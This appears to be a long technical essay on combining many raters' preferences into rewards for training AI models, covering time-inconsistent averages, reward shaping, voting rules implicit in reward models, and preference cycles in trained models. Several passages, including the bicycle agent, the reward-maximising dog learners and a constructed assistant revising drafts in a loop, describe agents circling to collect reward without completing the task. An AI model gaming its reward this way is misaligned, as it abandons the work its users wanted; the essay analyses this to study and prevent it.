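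Suppose two raters score a tutoring assistant whose student is stuck. Giving away the solution earns a reward of 10 immediately, while giving a hint earns 14 one turn later, when the student solves the problem herself. Rater 1's discount factor is 0.5 and Rater 2's is 0.9. The table shows each option's value at the moment of choice and five turns earlier.

| | Solution, at the moment of choice | Hint, at the moment of choice | Solution, five turns earlier | Hint, five turns earlier |
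|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 10 | 7 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Rater 2 | 10 | 12.6 | 5.90 | 7.44 |
| Average | 10 | 9.8 | 3.11 | 3.83 |

Rater 1 always prefers the solution and Rater 2 always prefers the hint, but their average switches from the hint to the solution as the choice gets closer. When the choice is five turns away, Rater 1 hardly cares about either reward, so Rater 2's preference determines the average and the assistant plans to give a hint. When it is time to choose, Rater 1 cares a great deal, and the assistant gives the solution instead, although nothing unexpected has happened.

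### Why no compromise is consistent

Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, proved that this reversal is unavoidable for weighted averages. If raters agree on the value of each reward, but at least two raters with nonzero weight have different discount factors, the average is present-biased. For some pairs of rewards, the group plans to wait for the larger one but takes the smaller one when it is close. With discount factors spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight on a reward t steps away is 1/(1 + t). Economists call this hyperbolic discounting and often use it to describe impulsive individuals.

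Giving the pair a single discount factor of 0.7, halfway between their own, makes the group time-consistent, but the group's choice can then go against a preference both raters share. In this example, the raters compare two streams of rewards over three turns.

| | 20, then 20, then 20 | 24.8, then 6, then 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 (0.5) | 35.0 | 35.3 |
| Rater 2 (0.9) | 54.2 | 54.5 |
| Compromise (0.7) | 43.8 | 43.7 |

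Both raters prefer the second stream, but the compromise picks the first. In their proof, Jackson and Yariv construct such a pair for any collective discount factor that isn't one of the raters' own.

Their main theorem, which also appears in the 2015 journal version, covers every way of combining the raters' values into one smooth utility function. It assumes that the raters judge a common stream of outcomes, that each has a constant discount factor, and that raters with the same factor also have the same tastes. If the collective utility function is time-consistent and never overrules a unanimous preference, it must follow one rater's preferences and ignore any that differ. The result needs several steps, because with only two, using the average discount factor satisfies both conditions.

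Majority voting over whole streams doesn't solve the problem either, because differences in patience can produce a majority cycle even among raters who agree on everything else. Jackson and Yariv give an example with discount factors of 0, 0.5 and 1 in which no rater, not even the median one, decides the outcome. In one version, the streams are (10, 10, 10), (11, 4, 16) and (12, 4, 13). The least and most patient raters prefer the second stream to the first, the two less patient raters prefer the third to the second, and the two more patient raters prefer the first to the third.

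### People choosing for a group

Jackson and Yariv (2014), in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, tested whether people who decide for others show the same reversal. Sixty subjects each made 38 choices between two sets of payments to a group of three other people in the laboratory. The researchers assigned discount factors to group members and calculated what each delayed reward would be worth to them, so nobody had to wait for money. In one pair of choices, the factors were 0.2 for Member 1 and 0.9 for Member 2, while Member 3 received 80 whatever the subject chose.

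| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice: 105 now | 105 | 105 | 80 | 290 |
| First choice: 160 one step later | 32 | 144 | 80 | 256 |
| Second choice: 105 one step later | 21 | 95 | 80 | 196 |
| Second choice: 160 two steps later | 6 | 130 | 80 | 216 |

The second choice is the first one delayed by a step. A subject who maximises the total takes the smaller reward in the first choice and the larger one in the second. More than a third of subjects did this. Across all such pairs, 75% of subjects were present-biased and only one of the 60 was time-consistent. The others showed the opposite bias or a mixture. Just under a third of subjects chose as if they cared only about the total, and the rest also gave some weight to equality.

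The group members' assigned preferences were consistent, so the reversals came from how subjects combined them. But subjects saw only the payments, in random order, and had little chance to notice that one choice was a delayed copy of another. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that people would defend such reversals if someone pointed them out. It is better evidence about raters who judge one turn at a time, since they have a similarly small chance of noticing how their choices relate.

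### Weights that change along the way

Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, argue that Jackson and Yariv's definition of time consistency is too strict because it also requires time invariance, which means that the group must rank future streams in the same way at every date. Without that requirement, a group can be consistent and still give weight to more than one member if, after each step, it multiplies each member's weight by her discount factor and rescales the weights to add up to one.

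In the tutoring example, the raters start with equal weights. After five turns, Rater 1's weight has fallen to 5%. The hint is then worth 12.3 and the solution 10, so the assistant gives the hint as planned. After ten turns, Rater 1's weight is below 0.3%, and Rater 2 decides almost everything. This also makes the assistant's behaviour depend on how long the conversation has lasted. It would give away the solution on the first turn but not on the sixth, and a student could restore Rater 1's influence by opening a new conversation.

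*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) arrives at the same rule for artificial agents. Its example shows that inconsistency can lead to the worst available result, not just a change of plan. At each step, an agent can work or play. Play earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, work earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9, and the agent adds the two values.

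| Plan | Value at the start |
|---|---|
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Always play | 1.00 |

The agent plays once and plans to work from then on. At the next step it faces the same choice, so it plays and postpones work again. It therefore always plays, even though it valued that plan least.

Pitis proves that no fixed way of combining objectives can rule this out in general. The combination would have to meet four conditions:

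- it follows the standard axioms for rational choice under uncertainty;
- it ranks tomorrow's options today as it will rank them tomorrow;
- it is indifferent between two prospects whenever every objective is;
- it works for any set of objectives and gives each one some influence.

Under the first and third conditions, the combined value must be a weighted sum with fixed weights. The second condition then requires every objective to have the same discount factor as the combination, which contradicts the fourth.

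The solution is to let the reward depend on history (to make it "non-Markovian"). After one step of play, the weight on play falls to 0.5 and the weight on work to 0.9. Playing once more before working is now worth 2.68, while working immediately is worth 2.70, so the agent starts work. The agent has to store one extra number per objective and update it at every step. If the discount factors never change, it can store a count of the steps instead.

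A language model can read the conversation so far, so it has the necessary memory. The difficulty is in the reward, because a rater who scores a turn without knowing how many turns came before it cannot give a score with the right weights.

This kind of consistency also means that the initial preferences determine behaviour at every later step, even if people's wishes change. Pitis therefore suggests blending the inherited weights with fresh ones at each step. In one test, the preferences shift over ten steps towards playing once every ten steps. When the blend is 95% inherited, the agent plays once, works for 23 steps, and then adopts the new pattern. Judged by the initial preferences, this plan is worth 3.163, against a maximum of 3.200.

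### Raters who share a horizon

Averaging is time-consistent if all raters have the same discount factor, as Pitis and Jackson and Yariv point out. A developer can impose a shared factor by asking raters to score each turn on its own merits, then discounting all the scores at the same rate. Pitis notes that earlier work on combining tasks assumed equal discounting without justifying it. If raters differ in patience, imposing a shared factor can overrule all of them, as the compromise of 0.7 did.

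Raters can also score completed conversations. Each rater then makes her own trade-off between early and late turns, and averaging the raters' scores gives each possible conversation a fixed score. If a plan leads to the highest-scoring conversation at the start, it still does halfway through, because every conversation that is still possible was also possible at the start. Millner and Heal show that their shifting weights have the same effect as constant weights on each person's total over the whole period. Judging completed conversations therefore achieves the same consistency without updating weights.

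A single score after forty turns gives the learning algorithm little information about which turns were good. Developers can add rewards for individual steps to guide it, but these can cause a different problem.

### Step rewards that don't change the goal

A policy is a rule for choosing the next step in each situation. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows which step rewards a developer can add without changing the best policy. The developer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. This leaves the best policy unchanged for any choice of Φ. Any other kind of added reward may change it, and the developer would need to know more about the environment to rule that out.

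The potential works like height on a hill. With no discounting (γ = 1), the agent earns a point for every metre it climbs and loses one for every metre it descends. Its total depends only on where the route starts and ends, so a route that returns to its start earns nothing overall. If all endings have the same potential, every complete route from a given start receives the same added total, so the ranking of those routes doesn't change. Discounting changes the arithmetic, but the potentials of the intermediate steps still cancel.

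An agent can get stuck in a loop if the developer rewards progress but doesn't penalise losing it. Suppose an agent can finish a task for a reward of 8 or walk around a loop that earns 1 per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, circling forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so the agent never finishes. Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998 when they rewarded a learning agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal. It learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward repeatedly.

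### Praise that rewards going in circles

People create such loops without meaning to. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) asked 39 people to train virtual dogs to walk along a path to a house without entering the garden. Participants responded to each move on a scale from a mild shock (−1) to a few treats (+1). Most people praised steps along the path and scolded steps into the garden. A dog that walked most of the way up the path and returned through the garden would have earned an average of 1.20 points per lap. Judging by participants' own answers about which mixtures of scolding and praise a dog would accept, 36 of the 39 created at least one profitable loop.

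Participants in that experiment saw isolated moves by different dogs. In a second experiment, reported in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), 37 people each trained one dog over eight simulated days. They did not know that the dog's improvement was scripted. On the last day it walked the loop, and 24 of the 37 still gave it a net positive reward for doing so. People praised correct steps less as the dog improved. In a longer version with seven perfect days before the loop, the average net reward for the loop was no longer distinguishable from zero.

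The strongest evidence comes from three further experiments, each with 180 people who trained real learning algorithms. Some algorithms treated feedback as a reward to maximise, and others as information about which action the teacher wanted. Those that treated it as information learned the whole task. The reward maximisers learned to stay on the path, but they often walked back and forth collecting praise instead of entering the house. Teachers didn't reduce their praise in response, and algorithms that were better at maximising reward were generally harder to train. Replacing the dog with a virtual child made little difference.

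The teachers' praise worked well as advice but badly as a reward, and the same could happen when raters mark each step of a solution as correct. If a developer adds up the marks, a solution with twenty correct steps earns more than an equally good one with five. A limit on length doesn't fully prevent this because, as Ho and colleagues point out, a learner with a few steps to spare can go around the loop before finishing the task.

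### Endless revision

Each of these teachers worked alone, but a group can create a loop even if none of its members would create one alone. In this constructed example, an assistant repeatedly revises its advice to the user whose colleague takes credit for her work. It gains a point when a majority of Ana, Ben and Chloe prefer the new draft to the previous one, and loses a point when a majority prefer the previous draft. Suppose each rater privately values their favourite draft at 2, their second choice at 1 and their last choice at 0. The table shows how much each revision changes the value each rater gets.

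| Revision | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Average | Reward by majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report to Talk | +1 | −2 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Talk to Wait | −2 | +1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Wait to Report | +1 | +1 | −2 | 0 | +1 |
| Whole loop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +3 |

Each rater assigns a fixed value to each draft, so her changes in value sum to zero around the loop, as do the average changes across raters. The majority vote discards the size of each change, so the assistant earns three points for three approved revisions that lead back to the original draft. Rewarding the margin of votes instead wouldn't remove the loop, because every revision passes by two votes to one and would still earn a positive reward.

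If there is also a fourth draft that all three raters prefer to the others, switching to it earns 1 point, and any later revision loses 1. With ten revisions available, switching to the fourth draft immediately and stopping earns 1 point, while circling among the other three earns 10. With no limit on revisions and a discount factor of 0.9, circling forever is also worth 10, so the assistant never writes the fourth draft.

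Deducting a point for each revision would stop the circling, but it would cancel the reward for switching to the best draft. If the reward is the margin of votes, deducting two points stops the loop and still leaves one point for a unanimous improvement, but it discourages every improvement that wins by only two votes to one. Averaging the raters' values removes the loop, provided that Ana's points mean the same as Ben's. Raters could also compare only the final draft with the first. Repeating the loop would then earn nothing, but any draft that a majority prefers to the first would earn as much as the best one.

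## Fitting one reward to everyone's comparisons

An ordinary reward model would not send the assistant round that loop of revisions. It gives each draft a fixed score, so the changes in score cancel out, just as each rater's changes in value did:

[r(Talk) − r(Report)] + [r(Wait) − r(Talk)] + [r(Report) − r(Wait)] = 0.

The same holds for a loop of any length. If an assistant always prefers the higher-scoring answer to a prompt, its preferences among the answers to that prompt can't form a cycle.

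A single set of scores fits raters poorly when their majorities cycle. Suppose a large group divides equally between Ana's, Ben's and Chloe's rankings, so that each majority in the cycle is two thirds. In the Bradley-Terry model, predicting those two-to-one odds takes a score lead of log 2 (about 0.69, using natural logarithms). The three leads around the cycle would therefore have to sum to 3 log 2, or about 2.08, but score leads around a cycle always sum to zero. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses these figures to show that no set of scores can match all three majorities. The best fit gives the three answers equal scores, which predicts an even split on every pair.

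The training loss measures how bad this fit is. For each comparison, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice. Predicting two thirds each time would give an average loss of 0.637, while predicting one half gives 0.693. The difference, 0.057, is the excess loss, and more comparisons from the same raters would not reduce it.

### What the representation leaves out

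A typical reward model turns the prompt and answer into a list of numbers, called a representation, and computes a score from it. Two answers with the same representation get the same score. Dong and colleagues show that the excess loss therefore has two parts.

For a given pair of answers, let p be the share of raters who prefer the first one and q the share that the scores predict. Let m be the average of p over all the pairs that the representation can't distinguish from this one. The excess loss on the pair is

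KL(p‖q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

which is zero only when q equals p. Now log(p/q) = log(p/m) + log(m/q), and the terms in 1 − p split in the same way. Within a group of indistinguishable pairs, m and q don't vary, so averaging over the group replaces p with m in the terms that contain log(m/q). This leaves

average excess loss = average KL(p‖m) + average KL(m‖q).

The first part is information that the representation discards. The second is the gap between what remains and what the scores predict. With the best possible scores, this gap is the disagreement that no scores can fit.

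In the cycle, a representation that records only whether the user should act treats Talk and Report as the same answer. Two thirds of the raters prefer Wait to Talk and one third prefer Wait to Report, which averages to an even split between acting and waiting. Equal scores predict an even split, so the entire excess of 0.057 comes from the lost information. A representation that distinguishes all three answers loses no information, but equal scores are still the best fit, and the same 0.057 now comes from disagreement that no scores can fit.

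Dong and colleagues prove that making a representation more detailed never increases the information it loses, and never reduces a lower bound on the disagreement that one reward can't fit. They tested this on Jester (joke ratings), Sushi (rankings of types of sushi) and MT-Bench (human judgments of chatbot dialogues). As they added dimensions to the representation, the loss from missing information fell and the loss from disagreement rose. The total loss was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions, and they conclude that a more detailed representation can make a reward model worse.

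That conclusion goes further than the theory supports. If each representation keeps everything the coarser one recorded, as their proofs assume, a reward model never has to use the extra detail, so the best achievable total can't rise. A rise in the measured total must have another cause, such as an imperfect fit. The shift between the two parts is the more reliable finding, and it means that a more detailed reward model reveals disagreements among the raters without resolving them.

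### The voting rule nobody chose

A reward model has to rank the answers even when the raters disagree. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that Bradley-Terry fitting ranks them by Borda count. The proof assumes that each answer can have any score and that raters compare every pair equally often.

At the best fit, a slight change to one answer's score neither raises nor lowers the loss. This happens exactly when the answer's predicted number of wins, across all its comparisons, equals its actual number. Suppose every pair is compared equally often and Talk has a higher score than Wait. The model then predicts that Talk does better than Wait against every other answer and wins more than half of their direct comparisons. Talk's predicted total is therefore higher, so its actual total must be too. This means the scores rank answers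 by total wins, which is the same as ranking them by Borda count.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. The Borda counts are 7 for red, 6 for blue and 2 for green, so red wins although three of the five people put blue first. The best-fitting scores predict that 58% of people prefer red to blue, but only 40% do.

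They generated 2,048 comparisons from this population and used them to train Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to name its favourite colour. After standard RLHF, it answered red almost every time. When they removed green without changing anyone's preference between red and blue, the trained model answered blue.

Red is a defensible choice, since everyone ranks it first or second and two people rank blue last. But the choice between red and blue depends on green, which nobody ranks first, and the developer never chose a rule that works this way.

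If raters don't compare every pair, the result also depends on which pairs they compare. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) makes this point with a three-way cycle. The table applies it to the three equal groups of raters.

| Pair that nobody compares | Ranking by fitted score |
|---|---|
| Talk and Wait | Talk, Report, Wait |
| Talk and Report | Report, Wait, Talk |
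| Report and Wait | Wait, Talk, Report |

In the first row, the scores fit the two observed majorities perfectly. They also predict that 80% of raters prefer Talk to Wait, but the true share is 33%, and the error can't be detected from the data. Whoever selects the comparisons can therefore influence the winner, much as a committee chair can. Missing comparisons like this one are normal in RLHF data.

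### When everyone prefers the lower-scoring answer

The Borda count never overrules a unanimous preference, but a real reward model can. It has to compute its scores from features of the text, so it can't give every answer whatever score fits best. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied linear rewards, which are weighted sums of fixed features. They proved that fitting such a reward with any of a broad class of convex losses, including the Bradley-Terry loss, can break two conditions:

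- if every rater prefers one answer to another, it should get the higher score;
- if the majority preferences form a consistent ranking that a linear reward can produce, the scores should follow it.

Their example for the first condition uses two features, which could be warmth and detail. Suppose 60% of raters value both equally, while 40% want less warmth and don't care about detail. Three answers have the feature values (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). The larger group ranks them in that order and the smaller group in reverse.

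The best-fitting scores for these answers are evenly spaced. If the weights on warmth and detail are w and d, the scores are 2w + d, w + d and 0, which are evenly spaced only if d is zero, so the fitted reward gives detail no weight. If we then add a near-copy of each answer, with the copy of the last one at (−0.01, 0.02), the fit hardly changes. Everyone prefers the copy of the last answer to the original. For the larger group, the gain in detail outweighs the loss of warmth, and the smaller group prefers less warmth. But the copy gets the lower score, because the reward depends almost entirely on warmth.

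Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain that disagreement among raters limits how large the weights can grow, like a budget. Large or frequent differences between answers most influence how this budget is divided. In the example, large differences that the raters dispute determine the weights, and a small difference on which they all agree has almost no effect.

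More flexible rewards don't necessarily solve this. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that polynomial rewards of any fixed degree can break both conditions, and that neural networks with a single hidden layer of fixed width and bounded weights can still contradict a unanimous preference. They also show that linear rewards meet the first condition if the comparisons cover all directions in the feature space evenly and the two answers are the same distance apart in every comparison. Even with such data, linear rewards can break the second condition. No developer could collect exactly such data, but the result is a reason to choose comparisons deliberately rather than use whatever the model generates.

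These proofs concern worst cases. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, measured how often the problem occurs in data from the Habermas Machine, in which the five members of a group each ranked four statements per question. A linear Bradley-Terry reward fitted to 500 of these questions reversed 2.2% of the unanimous preferences and 22.7% of the majority preferences that were not unanimous.

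### A majority of one

In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They proved that reward fitting follows the majority ranking whenever a consistent one exists, and gives the top score to a Condorcet winner whenever there is one. They assume that exactly one rater compares each pair of answers, and that each answer can have any score. Every answer then wins or loses each contest outright, so its Borda count is the number of contests it wins, and a Condorcet winner has the highest count because it wins them all. Xiao and colleagues think this helps explain why RLHF works well in practice, since having two people label every comparison would double the cost.

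The two results are compatible because Ge and colleagues restrict the scores to a linear function and Xiao and colleagues don't. They also use the word "majority" differently. When only one person judges each pair, that person's choice counts as the majority, so the reward identifies the winner according to the labels, which may not be the winner according to the population.

Suppose one of the five people with favourite colours is drawn at random, separately for each pair of colours, to judge that pair. Red beats both other colours in 40% of the resulting datasets, blue beats both others in 36%, and the remaining 24% contain a cycle. When one colour beats both others, the theorem guarantees that the fitted reward gives it the top score. That colour is blue in only 36% of the datasets, even though a majority of the five prefers blue to each of the others.

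A reward model also pools single labels when the same comparison recurs. In Maura-Rivero and colleagues' experiment, each of the 2,048 comparisons had one label, but they covered only three pairs of colours. The model pooled the labels for each pair, and red won, as the Borda count predicts. Real answers seldom recur word for word, but a reward model gives similar scores to similar answers, which has much the same effect. The Borda result therefore probably better describes a reward model trained on many similar comparisons.

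### Other rules and what they give up

A developer can choose the voting rule openly and apply it before fitting the reward model, as Conitzer and colleagues propose. Xiao and colleagues analyse the simplest version, which gives each pair a single majority label. The fitted scores then follow the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by the number of majority contests they win. This rule respects unanimous preferences and always puts a Condorcet winner first, so blue would win.

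This approach needs several labels for each comparison, and it discards the size of each majority. Its guarantees also depend on the scores being unrestricted. Ge and colleagues prove that if the reward must be linear, no rule that uses only the majority results can always respect unanimous preferences.

Their own rule for linear rewards also uses unanimous preferences. It ranks answers from the top down, filling each place with the answer that beats the most others by majority, among those that a linear reward could put there without overruling a unanimous preference. The rule meets both conditions, but it assumes that each rater's ranking comes from a linear reward.

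Nasipuri and colleagues drop that assumption. They add an adjustment to each answer's score and look for the smallest total adjustment that satisfies the conditions. Where majority preferences form a cycle, they leave some of them out. The adjustments exist only for answers in the data, so a developer must score new answers with the linear part alone, without the guarantee. In the Habermas Machine data, the linear part from their best method reversed 1.4% of the unanimous and majority preferences combined, compared with 17.5% for the Bradley-Terry reward. However, they measured this on the rankings they had fitted, so it isn't evidence that the method would do better on new answers.

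Another option is to do without scores. In Nash learning from human feedback, a preference model predicts how often raters would choose one answer over another. The developer then trains the language model towards a policy that no other policy would beat on average. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the ideal result is the maximal lottery, provided indifferent raters choose at random. In their experiments, this training produced blue almost every time, with or without green among the options. When the preferences formed a three-way cycle, the model named each colour about a third of the time. Standard RLHF on the same cycle settled on one colour, which happened to be green.

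A maximal lottery's probabilities aren't proportional to the sizes of the groups. Pásztor and colleagues give a formula for three groups with cyclic rankings when no group is a majority. Suppose 40% of raters share Ana's ranking, 35% Ben's and 25% Chloe's. The lottery picks Talk 50% of the time, Report 20% and Wait 30%. Ben's group is larger than Chloe's but gets its favourite less often, because each answer's probability depends on the margin between the other two.

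*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) aims to make each answer's probability reflect the share of raters who rank it first. Pairwise comparisons give only upper limits on these shares. If 40% of people prefer red to blue, no more than 40% can have red as their favourite. Kim and colleagues find the lowest such limit for each answer and make the probabilities proportional to these limits. In the colour example, the limits are 40% for red, 60% for blue and zero for green, which equal the shares of first choices.

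They also prove that no rule can both guarantee every group's favourite some minimum proportion of its share and always choose a Condorcet winner. Here the Condorcet winner, blue, is chosen only 60% of the time. Their method's picks are also less popular on average. In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, its picks beat a random film 60% of the time, compared with 78% for standard RLHF. A developer can adjust one parameter to move between proportionality and popularity.

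Pásztor and colleagues propose training a "Leader" to give a first answer and a "Follower" to improve on it, which removes the need to randomise. In the cycle, the Leader gives the largest group's favourite, and the Follower replies with the answer that beats it. A user who keeps asking for something better gets Talk, then Wait, then Report, then Talk again. This is useful if she is choosing between pictures, because she will see her favourite within three tries, but if she wants to know what to do about her colleague, the advice changes every time she asks.

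### Verdicts on different prompts

All these methods choose between answers to the same prompt, and raters don't compare answers to different prompts. A single score therefore ranks the answers to each prompt, but it doesn't ensure that the top-ranked answers to different prompts are consistent with each other.

Suppose a user asks the three questions from the court example separately. By two votes to one, the majority answers yes on the contract, yes on the broken promise and no on liability. A reward model can score "yes" higher by log 2 on the first two prompts and "no" higher by log 2 on the third, which predicts every vote share exactly. The comparisons contain no cycle, and the model has no excess loss. Each top-scoring answer has majority support, but the three answers contradict one another. Better data or a larger reward model would not remove the contradiction, because it is already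 in the majority votes.

Unlike a majority cycle, this problem leaves no trace in the training loss. Raters could prevent it by judging the answers to all three questions together. The judges would then compare complete opinions, and presumably none would favour an opinion in which there is a contract and a broken promise but no liability. But the developer would have to know in advance which questions belong together, and users can ask them in separate conversations.

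### Random answers within one conversation

Randomising doesn't remove this problem. With two options, a maximal lottery always picks the majority's choice unless there is a tie, so an assistant that runs a new lottery for each of the court's questions answers yes, yes and no every time. With Kim and colleagues' method, the chance of a yes would be two thirds for the first two questions and one third for the last. If the draws are independent, the three answers contradict one another with probability 13/27, or about 48%. An assistant that picks Talk, Report or Wait with equal chances will also change its advice two times out of three when the user asks the same question again.

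A language model's turns aren't independent, because its earlier answers are part of the text it continues. If raters see the whole conversation and mark down contradictions, training should push later answers to fit the earlier ones. The assistant would then behave much like List's committee, which lets past decisions bind later ones, and the order of the questions could decide whether the defendant is liable. Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested only one-word answers to a single prompt, so their experiments don't show whether a trained model would make its later answers fit its earlier ones.

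The system can avoid both problems by picking one rater at random at the start of a conversation and answering every question as that rater would. Since each rater is consistent, every conversation is too, whatever the order of the questions. However, Kim and colleagues show that no method can learn this rule from pairwise comparisons alone, because groups with different favourites can split the same way on every pair. A developer would need a separate model of each rater. Two users with the same question could also get opposite answers, which might be fine for jokes but not for legal advice.

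### Cycles in trained models' choices

A trained model's choices can form a cycle even if its reward model gave each answer a single score. "Which joke is funnier, A or B?" and "Which joke is funnier, C or A?" are different prompts, so the answer "A" can get a different score for each.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, looked for such inconsistencies in seven open-weight models. They asked each model to compare every pair within four sets of 50: jokes, people in moral dilemmas about a runaway car, American cities by population, and isotopes by half-life. They used four wordings, presented each pair in both orders, and repeated the questions.

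Their test is stricter than looking for cycles. Suppose a model's choices come from one underlying ranking plus independent noise. If it usually picks A over B and B over C, it should pick A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. In nearly every case, the models broke this pattern more than a single noisy ranking could explain, and the result held when the researchers fixed the wording and the order. Some violations were full cycles. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

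Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model contains several coherent rankings and uses one of them on each occasion, much as a group of consistent raters can produce a majority cycle. They fitted mixtures of up to five rankings and tested them on pairs left out of the fitting. In most cases the mixtures predicted the choices at least as well as a single ranking, with the largest gains on the moral dilemmas and the half-lives. Human answers to the moral dilemmas also fitted a mixture, in which a ranking that favours children and pregnant women accounted for 59% and one that favours high-status people for 26%. Gemma 4 31B's answers fitted a single ranking close to the first of these.

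The factual questions suggest that the models' multiple rankings may come from confusion rather than from disagreement among raters. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third by population in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. This can't reflect a difference in values, and Chawla and colleagues call it structured confusion. OLMo 3 7B needed the equivalent of 4.9 rankings for the cities but only 2.4 for the moral dilemmas. The 4.9 figure is uncertain because it is close to the method's maximum of five, and in tests on artificial data the method was less accurate with five rankings than with four or fewer.

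Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that errors correlated across items could look like a mixture, and that they have no independent evidence for the separate rankings. Their results are good evidence that models' choices are inconsistent across related questions, but they don't show that combining raters' judgments caused the inconsistency. To test that, researchers would have to train two otherwise identical models, one on raters who agree and one on raters who disagree, then ask both the same related questions.

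## Judging tokens and turns with and without looking ahead

A group that votes on one token at a time can miss a text that would beat every alternative. Suppose three raters write a two-token text by majority vote, and each token is either L or R.

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | LL | RL | RR | LR |
| Rater 2 | LR | RL | RR | LL |
| Rater 3 | RL | RR | LL | LR |

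If each rater votes for the first token of her favourite text, L wins by two votes to one. Raters 1 and 3 then prefer LL to LR, so the final text is LL. But RL is the Condorcet winner. It beats LL and LR by two votes to one, and all three raters prefer it to RR. Rater 2 voted for L because LR is her favourite text, but LL is the one she likes least.

Now suppose the raters foresee the second vote. They know that L will lead to LL, and that R will lead to RL because everyone prefers RL to RR, so in effect the first vote is between LL and RL. Raters 2 and 3 vote for R, and the group writes RL.

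Rater 2 had a complete text in mind, but she forgot that the others would help to finish it, so she didn't predict how they would vote. If any one of these raters chose both tokens by herself, starting with the first token of her favourite would get her that favourite. Ordinary short-sightedness is different because it can lead a rater astray even when she works alone. For example, she might end the first line of a limerick with "orange" because it sounds good, without considering how the text can continue.

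With an odd number of raters and two options per vote, this kind of foresight always finds the Condorcet winner if there is one, because that text wins every vote it reaches. Xia and colleagues proved that if there isn't one, the result can be a text near the bottom of everyone's ranking. Foresight also takes a lot of computation. Reasoning back from the last of twenty votes means considering about a million complete texts, and a real vocabulary has far more than two tokens. Practical methods need a way to estimate where a token will lead with less computation.

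### What a token is worth

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) describes text generation as a decision process. The current situation is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, the actions are the tokens in the vocabulary, and choosing a token adds it to the end of the text. The value of a token is the expected total reward if the model adds it and then continues as well as possible. A model that used these values to choose tokens would be looking ahead at every step.

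Rafailov and colleagues show that DPO, which trains a model directly on comparisons of complete answers, teaches it such values indirectly. Let β be the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. For each token, the two models' probabilities then satisfy

β log(trained model's probability / starting model's probability) = r + V(after) − V(before).

Here r is the reward for the token itself, and V is the value of the text before and after adding it, allowing for the penalty. The left-hand side works as a score for the token. The V terms have the same form as the potentials that Ng, Harada and Russell add to a reward, so the intermediate ones cancel when the token scores are added up. The total is the reward for the complete answer minus a constant that depends only on the prompt, so it ranks complete answers to that prompt exactly as the original reward does.

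In the two-token example, suppose the raters compare complete texts and a developer fits Bradley-Terry scores to every pair. The scores are about 1.14 for RL, 0 for LL and RR, and −0.37 for LR. If the starting model picks L and R with equal chances and β is 1, the ideal trained model opens with R 71% of the time and follows it with L 76% of the time. An opening R scores +0.35 and an opening L scores −0.54, although two of the three raters' favourites begin with L. Nobody had to judge a single token or predict a vote, because the comparisons already covered complete texts. The raters still disagree, and the fitted reward handles this by ranking the texts by Borda count, which happens to put the Condorcet winner first here.

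Real training only approximates this ideal. Rafailov and colleagues trained a small model, Pythia 2.8B, to summarise Reddit posts, then inspected its token scores. In one example, they changed a summary of a job offer so that the salary rose from 38,000 to 250,000 and the entry-level job became a management position. The scores changed at the false details and stayed much the same elsewhere. This is encouraging but rests on a few hand-picked examples.

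Rafailov and colleagues also tested whether the model could find better summaries with beam search, which keeps several promising partial texts at each step instead of one. Keeping five improved the win rate against the dataset's preferred summaries by 10–15%, with GPT-4 as the judge. Keeping more than five made the summaries much longer and lowered the win rate, which they interpret as over-optimisation. Searching further ahead helps only if the scores at the end of the search are reliable.

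### Labels from people and scores from a formula

A developer can get feedback on single steps by asking people to label them or by calculating scores from labels on whole answers. Only the first method adds information about what raters think of particular steps, because calculated scores just spread the information in the whole-answer labels over more tokens.

*TokenRatio* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) calculates token scores from pairs of answers in which a rater preferred one to the other. At each position, it treats the next token of the preferred answer as better than the next token of the rejected answer. The two answers soon diverge, so these tokens follow different text. If the preferred answer was already ahead, a correction reduces the next token's credit.

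One version of the method defines a token's value as the expected reward if the starting model writes the rest, rather than the reward for the best possible continuation. An ambitious opening that the starting model usually spoils would therefore get a low value, even if a better writer could turn it into the best answer.

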